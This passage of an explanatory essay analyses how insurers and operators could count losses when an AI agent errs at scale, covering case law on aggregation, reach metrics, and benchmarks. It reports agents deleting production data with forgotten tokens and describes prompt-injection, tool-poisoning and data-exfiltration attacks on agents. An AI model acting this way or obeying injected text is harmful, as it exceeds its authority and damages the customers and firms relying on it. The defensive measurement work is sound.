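Solicitors' insurers then pressed for broader wording. In 2005, the Law Society, which set the minimum terms for solicitors' insurance, allowed policies to combine claims from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". The courts considered that wording in *Woodman*. A developer had raised money from investors for two holiday resorts, one in Turkey and one in Morocco. Its solicitors were supposed to hold the money until there was enough security for it. The developer collapsed, and the investors alleged that the solicitors had released the money too early. The 214 claimants sought more than £10m in total,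 and the policy limit was £3m per claim.

This time the insurer wanted aggregation, because treating all the claims as one would cap its payment at £3m. The average claim was only about £47,000, so most separate claims would have fallen well within the limit. The High Court refused to combine any of them, because no investor's transaction depended on another's. The Court of Appeal thought this too strict and required an "intrinsic" relationship between the transactions. The UK Supreme Court found that term unhelpful and looked at how the investments were connected. Investors in the same resort had paid for a common project and shared a trust meant to protect them, so their claims counted as one. The two resorts had different sites and trusts, and their "striking similarity" wasn't enough to combine the two groups of claims, at least on the facts then before the judges. The insurer therefore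 faced two limits, or at most £6m.

### Applying the wordings to an agent

The bulk command is a single act and a single event with one originating cause, so the losses it causes should count as one loss under any of these wordings. It is much less certain that the losses from the 10,000 separate commands would count as one.

Under an originating-cause clause, the losses probably still count as one. In *Spire*, the surgeon Ian Paterson operated on patients without their informed consent for around 14 years. He left breast tissue behind in some patients who needed a mastectomy and operated on others who did not need surgery. About 750 former patients brought claims, and the hospital company, Spire, argued that the two kinds of misconduct were separate causes, which would have entitled it to £20m. The Court of Appeal found one cause, Paterson's disregard for his patients' welfare, and capped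 the payment at £10m. One misreading over a few months seems easier to treat as a single cause than Paterson's misconduct.

If the same model is given the same sentence in every session, the model and the sentence together look like the continuing state of affairs that Lord Mustill had in mind. A lawyer could object that a surgeon is one person with lasting habits, whereas an agent may start every session afresh. This objection seems weak in that case, because the model and the sentence outlast each session.

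An event clause favours the opposite answer, because the agent kept each deposit at a different time. In *Caudle v Sharp*, an earlier dispute that Lord Mustill reviewed in *Axa*, arbitrators treated one underwriter's failure to research asbestos risks as a single event behind 32 loss-making contracts. A High Court judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision in 1995. By the same reasoning, an agent's misreading probably isn't an event either. The firm's best reply would be to identify something that happened on a particular date, such as the model update on 3 March or the saving of the note about working days. If the agent had written a script that sent all 10,000 commands in one night, starting the script would look very much like an event.

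Under the wording in the Lloyds TSB case, the travel firm would probably recover nothing. Keeping one customer's deposit did not help cause the next customer's loss, so the acts did not together result in each claim. Lord Hobhouse's example offers the firm some support, since all the mistakes came from a single document. But in his example the document misled the customers, whereas here only the agent misread it.

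The answer under the solicitors' wording would depend on whether the bookings were related. The agent's acts were similar, but the customers bought separate holidays and shared little beyond a seller and its standard terms. That makes them look more like investors in different resorts than in the same one. The answer might change if all 10,000 customers had paid into a common fund to charter the same ships.

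Unlike human mistakes, the 50 copies raise the question of whether identical agents are one actor or 50. In *Cox v Bankside*, an earlier case in the same litigation as *Axa*, three underwriters had made the same mistake about the same kind of business. Mr Justice Phillips counted three originating causes, because each man had acted on his own misunderstanding. By analogy, 50 copies would mean 50 causes. It also matters that each travel firm chose to use the agent, gave it a credential and failed to check its work, because a customer's claim against her travel firm depends largely on what that firm did.

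However, the three underwriters each had their own experience and judgement, while the copies all run the same model. A flaw from one training run is present in every copy, and correcting the model could correct all 50 at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out this kind of upstream failure because it can cause losses for many insurers at the same time. The paper also points out that a dispute may depend on whether the AI was the cause of the loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

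Correlated losses don't necessarily share one legal cause, since the three underwriters' losses were correlated but did not. The argument for a single originating cause seems strongest if all 50 copies worked correctly until the same update. It is much weaker if the firms had ignored earlier complaints, or if the agents went wrong at different times for partly different reasons.

These judgments all concern human mistakes, so they are only analogies for how to count an agent's mistakes. A policy could specify the count directly, for instance by treating all losses from one model version as one claim. Zhu proposes separate limits for AI losses and explicit rules for dividing losses with mixed causes. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but they relied mostly on insurers' public statements, so their comparison shows what insurers claim to cover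 and not how a particular contract would count 10,000 errors.

A Mondaq commentary on the Hugging Face attack addresses an earlier question, whether an autonomous agent's activity triggers cover at all. It calls the answer "far from clear" because insurers did not draft current wordings with fully autonomous systems in mind. A firm whose policy doesn't define the unit should expect either side to dispute the count once it knows which count is better for it financially.

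### What an operator should count

An operator's limit has to count something that software can measure before the action takes effect, such as tool calls, the accounts they would change, or money. It can't depend on a court's finding about the cause, because decisions and underlying causes usually become clear only afterwards, if at all.

Suppose the travel firm allows the agent to change at most 100 accounts per tool call. This blocks the bulk command, but none of the 10,000 separate commands, because each changes only one account. The agent could still make the bulk change by splitting it into 100 calls of 100 accounts each. A limit of 500 accounts per task has a similar weakness, because the agent will never reach it if every cancellation starts a new task.

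Counting the customers affected over a period, across all tasks and sessions, avoids both problems. With a budget of 500 forfeited deposits a week, the agent would have to stop after 500, however it had divided the work. The budget also counts correct forfeitures, so it could stop an agent that was working properly in a busy week. It would still miss a mistake that was spread out enough. If the 10,000 errors were spread evenly over six months, there would be about 385 a week, which is below the limit of 500.

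No limit set at a single travel firm can address errors across all 50 copies of the agent. Each firm would see only 200 wrongly kept deposits, perhaps eight a week. The company that supplies the agent to all of them could more easily notice the pattern, but only if the firms report their errors or let it see what the agent does.

Causes are still worth recording, even though a limit can't be based on counting them in advance. If the log of each action includes the model version, the version of the instructions and the session, the firm can use one customer's complaint to find the others affected by the same misreading. The log would also be evidence in a dispute about aggregation, although it might help the insurer as easily as the firm.

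The operator should also compare the unit in its limits with the unit in its insurance. If the policy treats each customer's loss as separate and applies a £1,000 deductible to each, the travel firm bears every £500 loss itself, however many there are. With the budget of 500 forfeited deposits a week, it could lose up to £250,000 a week, uninsured, from wrongly kept deposits.

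## How reach is measured

Before a firm gives an agent a credential, it can work out the potential reach, which is the most that one action with that credential could affect. When the agent proposes a command, software can count what that command would affect. After the command runs, the firm can find the realised reach by comparing its systems with their earlier state. These figures can differ greatly. In the fee example, the potential reach was two million customers throughout, but the realised reach of each action was one customer until the agent left out the condition.

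### The largest set that one call can affect

Let *K* be a credential and C(*K*) the set of calls that it permits. Each call *c* would affect a set of customers U(*c*), a set of records D(*c*) and a set of systems S(*c*). Potential reach consists of three numbers:

max |U(*c*)|, max |D(*c*)|, max |S(*c*)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set, and each maximum is taken over every call in C(*K*), including calls nobody would sensibly make. For example, the fee command without its condition belongs to C(*K*) because the database accepts it, even if the agent is unlikely to send it. The three maxima can come from different calls, so a single command may not reach all three.

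The definition covers one call at a time, so it misses an agent that works through all two million accounts one by one. A firm also needs the union of the sets, which is everything the agent could affect through any number of calls.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a quantity closer to the union, for chains in which one agent delegates work to another. For an agent *p*, the "maximal blast radius" is

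BR(*p*) = R(S(*p*)) ∩ { *r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*p*) − β_consumed(*p*) }

Here S(*p*) is the agent's set of permissions, and R(S(*p*)) is the set of resources those permissions reach. Each resource *r* has a weight, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, which the operator's infrastructure assigns at deployment. β_max is a budget, and β_consumed is how much of it the chain has already used. The result is the set of reachable resources whose weights fit within the remaining budget. With a budget of 1 and 0.6 already used, 0.4 remains, so the set excludes a customer database with a weight of 0.7 but includes a log store with a weight of 0.2.

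The paper proves that this set can't grow along the chain if each agent passes on no more permissions and no more remaining budget than it has. This limit applies even to a helper agent three steps removed from the one the firm configured. But the formula returns a set of resources, and a database is one resource whether it holds data on 500 people or five million. The number of people matters only if whoever chose the weights took it into account.

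### A small permission graph

A database accepts endless different commands, so nobody can list every call in C(*K*). A permission graph makes the problem manageable. Its nodes are agents, credentials, data and programs, and an edge between two nodes means that the first can use or change the second. Shi and colleagues cite research that defines an action's scope of impact as all the resource nodes that a subject can access in such a graph.

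Take a gym chain with 80,000 members and an agent that handles their requests. The agent has two credentials:

- A helpdesk token lets it answer support tickets, one per call. A mail program sends each answer to the member who wrote in.
- A database token lets it change or delete rows in two tables. One contains 80,000 memberships, one per member, and the other contains 210,000 class bookings made by 30,000 members.

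Two other programs use the membership table. The billing program rewrites next month's 80,000 draft invoices when memberships change, and the door system checks who may come in.

An assessor finds the potential reach by tracing paths from the agent to its credentials, then to the data each credential can change, then to the programs that react to that data. For each path, the assessor asks how much the largest permitted call would affect.

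| Largest call on each path | Members | Records | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one ticket | 1 | 1 | 2 (helpdesk, mail) |
| Change every membership | 80,000 | 160,000 | 3 (database, billing, doors) |
| Delete every class booking | 30,000 | 210,000 | 1 (database) |
| **Potential reach** | **80,000** | **210,000** | **3** |

The 160,000 records in the second row are the memberships plus the draft invoices. Changing the memberships affects the most members, and deleting the bookings affects the most records.

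Suppose the gym replaces the database token with one that can change only one membership per call and can't touch the bookings. The potential reach falls to one member and two records, but it stays at three systems because billing and the doors react to a single change just as they react to 80,000.

Deciding how far to follow the edges is hard. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* stops at three steps from the service under repair, because a pilot study found that effects further out made up less than 2% of the total degradation. That limit seems sensible for slow or failing services, where each step may absorb some of the trouble. But a wrong price stays just as wrong when the billing program copies it to the accounting program, which copies it to a tax return. For mistakes in data, it is safer to follow the edges until they lead to nothing new.

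### What the graph leaves out

A permission graph includes only the connections that somebody knew about. Perhaps a former employee at the gym wrote a script that cancels a member's locker whenever the membership status changes. If nobody documented the script, the graph has no edge for it, and the potential reach in the table is too low.

A graph can also miss forgotten credentials. If PocketOS had graphed its systems from the credentials its agent was supposed to use, the graph would probably have shown access to the staging environment only. The token the agent used to delete the production volume was in an unrelated file. A more careful graph would include a node for every file the agent can read and an edge for each token found in those files. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026), an article by a security vendor, similarly defines blast radius by what an agent can reach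 while running, which may differ from the access listed in its configuration. The article warns about agents that run with their creator's administrator access, whoever is using them.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies agents that answer questions by querying databases. Many of these agents connect through one shared account that can read far more than most of their users are allowed to. In one example, a user asks for a guide to a tax database with sample rows, and the agent returns personal records from a table that the user's own account could not open. A graph of the agent's reach therefore has to start from the account the agent uses, because a graph that starts from the user's permissions would miss this access.

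Combining tools can also let an agent do things that neither tool allows by itself. In the gym's table, answering a ticket reaches one member. But if the database token also lets the agent read memberships, the agent can paste all 80,000 into one answer, which the mail program will send to whoever wrote in. That single call would disclose data about every member. To catch such cases, the gym needs a second graph for disclosures, in which an edge means that one node can read data or pass it on.

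*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes tests of hijacked office agents in which one defence removed the tool for sending email. The usual success check recorded no successful attacks under that defence, but in one run the agent got a message to the attacker's outside address by inviting it to a calendar event. Someone drawing the graph by hand could easily forget that calendar invitations send email.

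Some disclosures don't correspond to any single edge in the graph. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker makes two permitted queries, one for the total tax paid in all regions and one for the total in all regions except the North. If the North has only one taxpayer, the difference between the two answers is what that person paid. Attacks that combined permitted queries step by step succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source systems, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent and none on Databricks' agent, with 25 attempts per system. A graph that marks yearly totals as harmless would not have shown any of the successful attacks.

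The potential reach calculated from a graph can be too low because the graph is missing edges. It also doesn't measure likelihood, so it can look alarming for an agent that has never sent a bulk command. For an agent that can write and run its own code, the starting assumption should be that it can do whatever its machine can do.

### Counting one command before it runs

Counting the effect of one proposed command is an easier problem, because the command already specifies what to change. If it selects rows by a condition, software outside the model can run the same condition as a count. For the mistaken price change on the basic plan, that would be:

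`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'basic'`

The answer, 400,000, arrives before any fee has changed. If some customers hold several accounts, replacing the asterisk with `DISTINCT customer_id` counts customers instead.

Counting the rows that a command selects can miss other rows that would change. Many databases contain triggers, small programs that run automatically when a row changes, and a count doesn't set them off. To include their effects, the software can run the real command inside a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database keeps or discards as a whole. It can then check which rows changed, including those changed by triggers in the same database, and undo everything.

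Rehearsing a command like this may lock the rows until the rehearsal ends, and locking two million accounts could hold up everyone using them. Some commands also can't be rehearsed safely. In MySQL, a widely used database, deleting a table takes effect immediately, even inside a transaction, so rehearsing a command like the one that destroyed data at Replit could destroy the data there too.

Deletions need a further step, because other records may depend on the deleted one. Suppose an agent removes one tour operator from a booking platform, where 240 bookings refer to that operator and 610 passenger records refer to those bookings. If the designers set deletions to cascade, the database deletes all 851 records but typically reports only one deleted row. Software can count the affected records beforehand by reading the database's description of how its tables are linked and counting the matching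 rows in each.

Somebody has to supply the number of customers who depend on a shared object. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume specified only the volume, and Railway had no obvious way of knowing how many rental firms depended on it. PocketOS knew the number and could have recorded it in a label on the volume, if Railway's software had been able to read the label and show it before a deletion.

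Software can also count what a call would disclose. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, place a program between the agent and its tools that searches each outgoing call for private information. The privacy cost of a call is

PC = Σ *S* · *E* · *N*

where the sum runs over the private items found. *S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is exposure, which ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. *N* is 0 if the tool needs the information and 1 if it doesn't. In their example, an agent asks an outside weather service about the full address of a cancer hospital. The hospital's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. Replacing the address with "New York, NY" brings the cost to zero, and the forecast is just as useful.

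Li and Xu's program added a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds, so checking every call needn't slow an agent noticeably. Its scores are probably too low, because the standard version found only about 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. An optional component raised this to 74% and added 26 milliseconds. The formula also adds up items regardless of whom they describe, so three facts about one patient can score the same as one fact about each of three patients.

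None of these methods works well when the effect happens outside the firm's own systems. A payment company won't let the firm make a real refund, look at the result and undo it. It may offer a test mode, but that contains no real customers to count. With email, software can expand a mailing list and count the addresses before sending, but it can't determine who will forward the message. The message also can't be taken back. Shi and colleagues put sending an email at the top of their scale of irreversibility, along with deleting logs.

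The data may also change between the count and the command. Suppose the agent is about to delete all closed accounts, and a count finds 60. A minute later, a scheduled import marks another 5,000 accounts as closed. The agent's command then deletes 5,060 accounts, although a reviewer approved 60. One remedy is to save the 60 account numbers and delete only those. Another is to count and delete within one transaction that prevents other programs from changing the relevant rows. Locking the rows this way works for a few seconds, but not for the hour a human reviewer may take to reply.

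An accurate count doesn't show whether a command is correct. A deliberate price change for 400,000 customers and a mistaken one produce the same count. Software can use the count to block a command, but deciding whether the agent should have sent it requires knowing what the user asked for.

### Comparing the systems before and after

Realised reach comes from comparing two states. Write before(*r*) for the contents of record *r* just before the action and after(*r*) for its contents afterwards. The affected records are

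{ *r* : before(*r*) ≠ after(*r*) }

where a record that exists in only one state also counts as different. The firm then looks up which customers the records belong to and repeats the comparison in each connected system.

In a busy system, other people change records too, so the comparison will include their changes. One solution is to replay the agent's changes alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a test with email, calendars and support tickets. After each run, software extracts every change the agent successfully made and applies those changes in order to a copy of the starting state to check the outcome. It then removes the changes the user had authorised, and those that remain are "collateral damage". In the fee command example, two million records changed and the customer was entitled to have one changed, so the collateral damage would be 1,999,999 records.

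The study tested 11 models on 201 tasks. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate depends heavily on tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails have that subject. The agent should have asked for clarification in these tasks, so any change counted as unauthorised. Agents made one in 38.8% of those runs, compared with 8.4% of runs in the other tasks. Unauthorised changes also seem more likely when records are linked. Agents made them in 22.1% of runs where the target belonged to something larger, such as a recurring series of meetings, compared with 9.4% where it stood largely alone.

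These rates count runs and do not measure the reach of each one. A run that added one stray comment to a ticket counts the same as one that sent unwanted invitations to a whole list of outside partners. The paper acknowledges that it measures whether agents stayed within their authorisation, not how serious the consequences were. Subtracting authorised changes is also easier in a test, where the researchers wrote down beforehand what each user had permitted. A firm would have to do the same for real requests, many of which are vague.

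State comparison also has limits. Reading or emailing data changes nothing in the database it came from, so the firm has to find disclosures in its access logs and mail records. The result also depends on when the firm makes the comparison. In the fee example, a comparison at 5pm would show changes in one system, but by the next morning it would show changes in three. The firm also needs a copy of the earlier state. PocketOS could not have made a full comparison until Railway restored the backups that had seemed lost.

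### DamageFlow and the Blast Radius Score

Most security tests of agents report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that a wrong draft message and a set of deleted files may both count as successes. It introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark intended to measure the difference.

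DamageFlow runs agents in isolated copies of four environments: email, a document collection, a code repository, and a tool registry in the style of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The paper also specifies calendar, file-system and customer-relationship environments, but the current version doesn't implement them. The customer-relationship environment would be the most relevant to aggregation risk because such software holds a firm's customer records.

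The benchmark includes four kinds of attack:

- **Indirect prompt injection** hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email.
- **Tool poisoning** puts the instructions in a tool's description.
- **Tool shadowing** uses one tool to interfere with how the agent uses another.
- **Multi-agent relay** gets one agent to pass the instructions on to the next.

After each run, fixed rules compare the environment with its earlier state and score the changes that took effect, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. The resulting Blast Radius Score has four parts: how sensitive the affected resource is, what the action did to it, how far the effect spread, and how much recovery would cost. The paper's abstract lists these parts but not their weights or the formula that combines them.

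In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate of 20%, but one had a Blast Radius Score 89 times as high as the other's. This is good evidence that agents with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage. Owiredu-Ashley also found a mismatch, using a different measure. A defence that labelled untrusted text lowered one model's attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs with the two most severe outcomes rose from one to three. Those are too few runs to conclude that the defence made severe outcomes more likely, but the success rate alone did not show that any had occurred.

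The ratio of 89 doesn't mean that one agent harmed 89 times as many people, because it depends on how the score combines its four parts. If the score multiplies them, an agent that did about three times worse on each part would score about 81 times higher. If it adds them, a ratio of 89 would require a much larger difference in at least one part. Different weights would also change the ratio for the same 80 scenarios.

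The paper also proposes a defence called BlastGuard. It turns the user's request into a graph of the permissions that the task needs, and tracks where untrusted text goes inside the agent. Before a call can change anything, BlastGuard rehearses it, checks it against a policy, and issues a token limited to that purpose. It also keeps a log for undoing changes. When BlastGuard blocks a call, the benchmark scores the damage that the call would have done, so the pilot can report prevented damage as well as actual damage. The accuracy of the prevented figure depends on the rehearsal, as it does for any count made before a command runs.

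In a small, controlled pilot, BlastGuard reduced unauthorised damage while keeping 87.5% of the agent's usefulness on legitimate tasks. If usefulness means the share of tasks completed, about one legitimate task in eight was lost, which many businesses would consider a serious drawback. The same researchers designed the attacks, the score and the defence. The pilot shows that the approach can work in a sandbox, but not how much damage it would prevent in a firm's live systems.

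### Levels instead of counts

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into five levels by how far the effect spreads, rather than using weights. A BR0 attack has no effect. A BR1 attack affects only the current response, and a BR2 attack persists for the rest of the session. A BR3 attack reaches the container the agent runs in, which is a sealed-off part of the machine. A BR4 attack reaches the machine itself, the network, or files outside the agent's workspace.

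They made 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source agents. The table shows the percentage of attempts at each level.

| System | BR0 | BR1 | BR2 | BR3 | BR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 76.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| DB-GPT | 59.3 | 10.7 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepAnalyze | 76.7 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| LAMBDA | 63.3 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

DB-GPT had the highest attack success rate, with about 41% of attempts having some effect, but none got beyond its container. DataInterpreter stopped 76% of attempts, yet 14 of the 150 reached the host machine or beyond, the most of any system. According to Wang and colleagues, DataInterpreter resisted so many attacks mainly because it often failed to connect to the database at all. They could not place the two commercial agents on this scale because those agents don't expose the execution records it requires.

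The levels describe technical boundaries, not the number of people affected. A single response that disclosed the tax records of two million people would be BR1 if it left no trace in the session, while writing one harmless file outside the workspace would be BR4. For aggregation risk, the disclosure should rank higher, although an engineer defending the machine may well care more about the stray file.

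Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale comes somewhat closer to measuring consequences. The level depends on whether the agent could reverse the action, whether the effect reached anyone other than the current user, and whether the agent gained or granted new access. Level 3 is an irreversible action that affects only the current user, and level 4 is one that reaches another party or something shared. The scale doesn't measure how many others are affected, so an unwanted email to one stranger and an unwanted email to two million customers are both level 4.

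Shi and colleagues include scope in a formula for the risk of a proposed action:

R = max(*r*_conf, *r*_rev, *r*_scope)

The three terms stand for data confidentiality, how hard the action is to reverse, and the scope of its impact. Scope is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that could affect global settings, critical infrastructure or many tenants. The definition includes no unit for scope and no rule for converting a number of customers into a score.

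Taking the maximum also means that once one term reaches the top of the scale, the others make no difference. A sent email already has the highest score for irreversibility, so an email to one person and an email to every customer get the same result. In one of their case studies, an attempted transfer of 100 units of currency from a single user's account gets a risk of 1.0, the highest value they use, so a bulk transfer from a million accounts could score no higher. This is reasonable if the only purpose is to decide when the agent must ask for confirmation, since it should ask before either transfer, but it makes the formula unsuitable for measuring reach.

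### Whether two firms can compare results

A measure of aggregation risk should count the people affected, not depend on anyone's choice of weights, and mean the same thing at different firms. The table shows whether each measure meets these criteria.

| Measure | Counts people? | Depends on chosen weights? | Comparable between firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential reach from a permission graph | Yes, if the data nodes carry customer numbers | No | Only if both firms search equally hard for edges |
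| Count before a command runs | Yes, for data the firm holds | No | Yes, with the same definition of a customer |
| Comparison of states | Yes, for changes but not disclosures | No | Yes, with the same definition and time window |
| *Bounded Agents* | No, resources | Yes | Only with shared weights |
| Score in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* | No, services | Uses traffic shares and fixed thresholds | No |
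| Privacy cost in Li and Xu | No, private items | Yes | Only with shared weights and the same detector |
| Blast Radius Score | No, as far as its four named parts show | Probably | On the same benchmark only |
| Levels in Wang and colleagues | No | No, but somebody has to order the levels | Roughly, for similar systems |
| Levels in Owiredu-Ashley | Only one person or more than one | No, but somebody has to order the levels | Roughly |
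| Scope in Shi and colleagues | No | Yes, in effect | No |

To test how much their weights mattered, Li and Xu changed them in 110 ways. The ranking of the privacy tools they compared stayed the same each time, which supports using the score to choose between tools. But a score of 10 at one firm isn't necessarily equal to a 10 at another, because changing the weights changes the scores.

The repair score labels a proposed repair low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those from 50 past incidents, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. A firm whose past incidents were all serious could therefore label a repair "low" when a firm with less serious incidents would label it "high".

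Plain counts work best, though they leave out how badly each person is affected. A firm could record a severity level alongside the three counts, rather than combine them into one score, so that readers can distinguish a trivial effect on a million people from a terrible one on ten. It would also help to report the share of customers affected as well as the number, since 10,000 customers would be 0.5% of the fee firm's accounts but might be all of a smaller firm's customers.

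Potential reach is the least reliable of the plain counts for comparing firms, because a firm that searches its agents' machines for forgotten tokens will usually report a larger number than an identical firm that never looked.

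## Why losses that arrive together are harder to bear and insure

Two firms can expect the same average yearly loss from their agents' mistakes but face very different dangers. If each mistake affects one customer, the firm pays a small, fairly steady sum every year. A firm whose agent can affect every customer with one action will usually pay nothing, but in a bad year it may owe more than it has.

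### The same average with a hundred times the spread

Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers and must repay any money they lose through an AI agent's mistakes. Each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of losing £100 this way. The expected annual loss is 10p per customer, or £1,000 in total, whether or not the customers' losses are related.

The spread around the average does depend on how the losses are related. Let σ² be the variance of one customer's loss, and let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the total for *n* customers is

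*n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

This is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of customers, with each covariance equal to ρσ². In the example, σ² is 100² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 10. The standard deviation of the total (the square root of its variance) is about £316 if the losses are independent and about £31,600 if a single action causes them all.

With independent losses, around ten customers lose money in a typical year, and the firm pays more than £2,000 in roughly one year out of 600. With a single action, it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and £1m in the other. A firm that sets aside £2,000 is therefore slightly less likely to run short with a single action. But if it did, it would be short by £998,000, compared with probably a few hundred pounds if the losses were independent. Past losses are also a poor guide to the risk from a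 single action, because the firm has a 98% chance of going 20 years without any loss.

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many customers.

| Correlation | Standard deviation, 10,000 customers | Per customer | Per customer, with 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £316 | 3.2p | 0.3p |
| 0.01 | £3,180 | 31.8p | 31.6p |
| 1 | £31,600 | £3.16 | £3.16 |

A correlation of 0.01 would arise if about 1% of each customer's risk came from an action that affects everyone and the rest came from separate mistakes. That 1% makes the spread ten times as wide. It also nearly eliminates the benefit of having more customers, since the spread per customer can't fall below σ√ρ however large the firm grows.

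Someone has to hold enough money to cover a bad year. If an insurer covered only this firm and investors wanted an 8% return on the capital behind the policy, the £1m needed for losses that arrive together would cost £80,000 a year, even though the expected loss is only £1,000. Independent losses would require £2,000 of capital, which would cost £160 a year.

Insurers avoid most of this cost by pooling risks. An insurer covering 100,000 such firms, whose losses are unrelated, would expect to pay 100 claims of £1m a year, give or take about ten, so it could charge each firm little more than £1,000. An action that affects all of one firm's customers may therefore ruin the firm but be manageable for a large insurer, as long as the other firms' agents don't fail at the same time.

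### Cost and the number of records

The example assumes that 10,000 losses cost 10,000 times as much as one. In practice, the total cost can grow more slowly or more quickly than the number of losses.

Recovery work grows more slowly than the number of customers affected when part of it is the same for any number. Engineers may need three days to find a fault whether it affected ten customers or a million. One repair can also fix everything, as when Railway restored PocketOS's volume and brought back all the rental firms' records together. If an agent had deleted each firm's data from a separate volume, somebody would have had to restore each volume.

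Other costs rise faster than the number of errors because the firm runs out of staff to deal with them. Suppose its support team can settle 500 complaints a day. The team could clear 400 wrong bills in a day, but 50,000 would take 100 days, and some customers would miss payments or leave while they waited. Lawsuits can also become likely only once enough people are affected. Hardly anyone would sue over £5, but a lawyer may well bring a case on behalf of two million people who each lost £5. Customers also tend to forgive a single wrong bill more readily than the news that every bill was wrong.

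The best-known estimates of how cost varies with the number of records come from data breaches. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* used nearly 200 insurance claims to estimate an expected cost of about $67,000 for a breach of 1,000 records ($67 per record) and $1.26m for a breach of a million ($1.26 per record). By that estimate, a breach of ten times as many records has an expected cost about 2.7 times as high. In 2014, the security researcher Jay Jacobs fitted the same kind of curve to survey data from the Ponemon Institute, and his estimate implies a cost about 5.8 times as high.

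Both factors are well below ten, so the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, but the two factors imply very different rates of decline. In Verizon's data, the number of records explained only about half of the variation in cost. That number may also partly reflect the type of data exposed, since a very large breach often consists of email addresses while a smaller one may contain medical files.

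These curves seem a reasonable first guess for an agent that discloses data. They would be a bad guide to the cost of the fee command, because the firm owes a refund to every customer it overcharged, and ten times as many refunds cost ten times as much. The curves also describe what a breach cost the firm or its insurer, and leave out most of what the customers lost.

### From one firm to many

The insurer with 100,000 firms collects a little over £100m a year in premiums. If all those firms rely on the same supplier, and one fault there costs each of them £1m, the claims come to £100bn. The expected loss per firm is still £1,000, but pooling no longer helps. Leung and colleagues therefore list independence of losses as one of six conditions that make a risk insurable. Another is a limit on the largest possible loss.

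Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same contrast when he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400m loss at one company but could not afford an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Leung and colleagues quote him calling this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The total may be no larger, since 10,000 losses of $40,000 also come to $400m. But a policy limit only caps what an insurer owes one company, and doesn't restrict how many other companies will claim on the same day. If 10,000 firms each have $5m of cover, the insurers' exposure is $50bn.

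*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest discussion of how AI agents could cause many losses at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which published the report with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies. Some of the losses it describes would start with a shared supplier. A software developer could release a badly configured update to every customer, or a cloud company could have an outage across a whole region. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind over 80% of business deployments, and a flaw in one of those models could spread to every application built on it.

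Separate firms can also suffer losses together without sharing a supplier. A hidden instruction that works on many different models could hijack agents from all three providers. A court ruling that widened liability for agents' mistakes would make thousands of existing policies riskier at once, even if no agent behaved differently. Trout and colleagues also treat interactions between agents as a kind of accumulation, in which one agent's behaviour changes another's and the effects feed back, much as automated trading can worsen a market crash.

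They also give reasons why a shared model may cause less correlation than its market share suggests. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a replacement. Having a replacement is good protection against an outage, but it probably helps less when a model keeps working and gets something wrong, because nobody would know to switch.

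Whether a shared fault causes a loss at each firm also depends on what that firm's agent is allowed to do. If a model update makes agents careless about database conditions, a firm whose token can change only one account per call loses very little. The share of firms using one model is therefore an upper limit on how many could suffer from a fault in it, and the real number may be much lower. Trout and colleagues conclude that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or that insurers can manage it by excluding it from policies, though they expect this to change quickly. They cite tests of attacks that spread between agents, but these have so far produced no major loss.

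Losses can also accumulate within one firm's insurance. Chubb, a large insurer, warns that a single AI incident often triggers several policies. After the fee command, the firm might claim on its cyber policy for restoring the data and on its professional liability policy for the overcharged customers. Its directors might claim on their own policy if shareholders sue. An insurer that sold all three policies could have to pay up to the limit on each because of one missing condition.

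### What the AIUC report claims

Trout and colleagues write that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it sits in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Silent cover isn't necessarily bad for the policyholder, since the insurer may well have to pay, but the insurer never priced the risk. It also can't add up how much of its exposure depends on one provider, because a policy that doesn't mention agents is unlikely to record which model the firm uses.

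Press coverage, such as Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, presented the 90% as the report's own finding, but the report took it from a fact sheet by Aon, which employs three of the report's co-authors. The report also quotes a remark that many insurers don't know how exposed they are because they ask no questions about AI and have no data. If so, nobody can have measured the share precisely. "Most of it" is a safer reading than 90%, and it is plausible because policies written specifically for AI are still rare and small.

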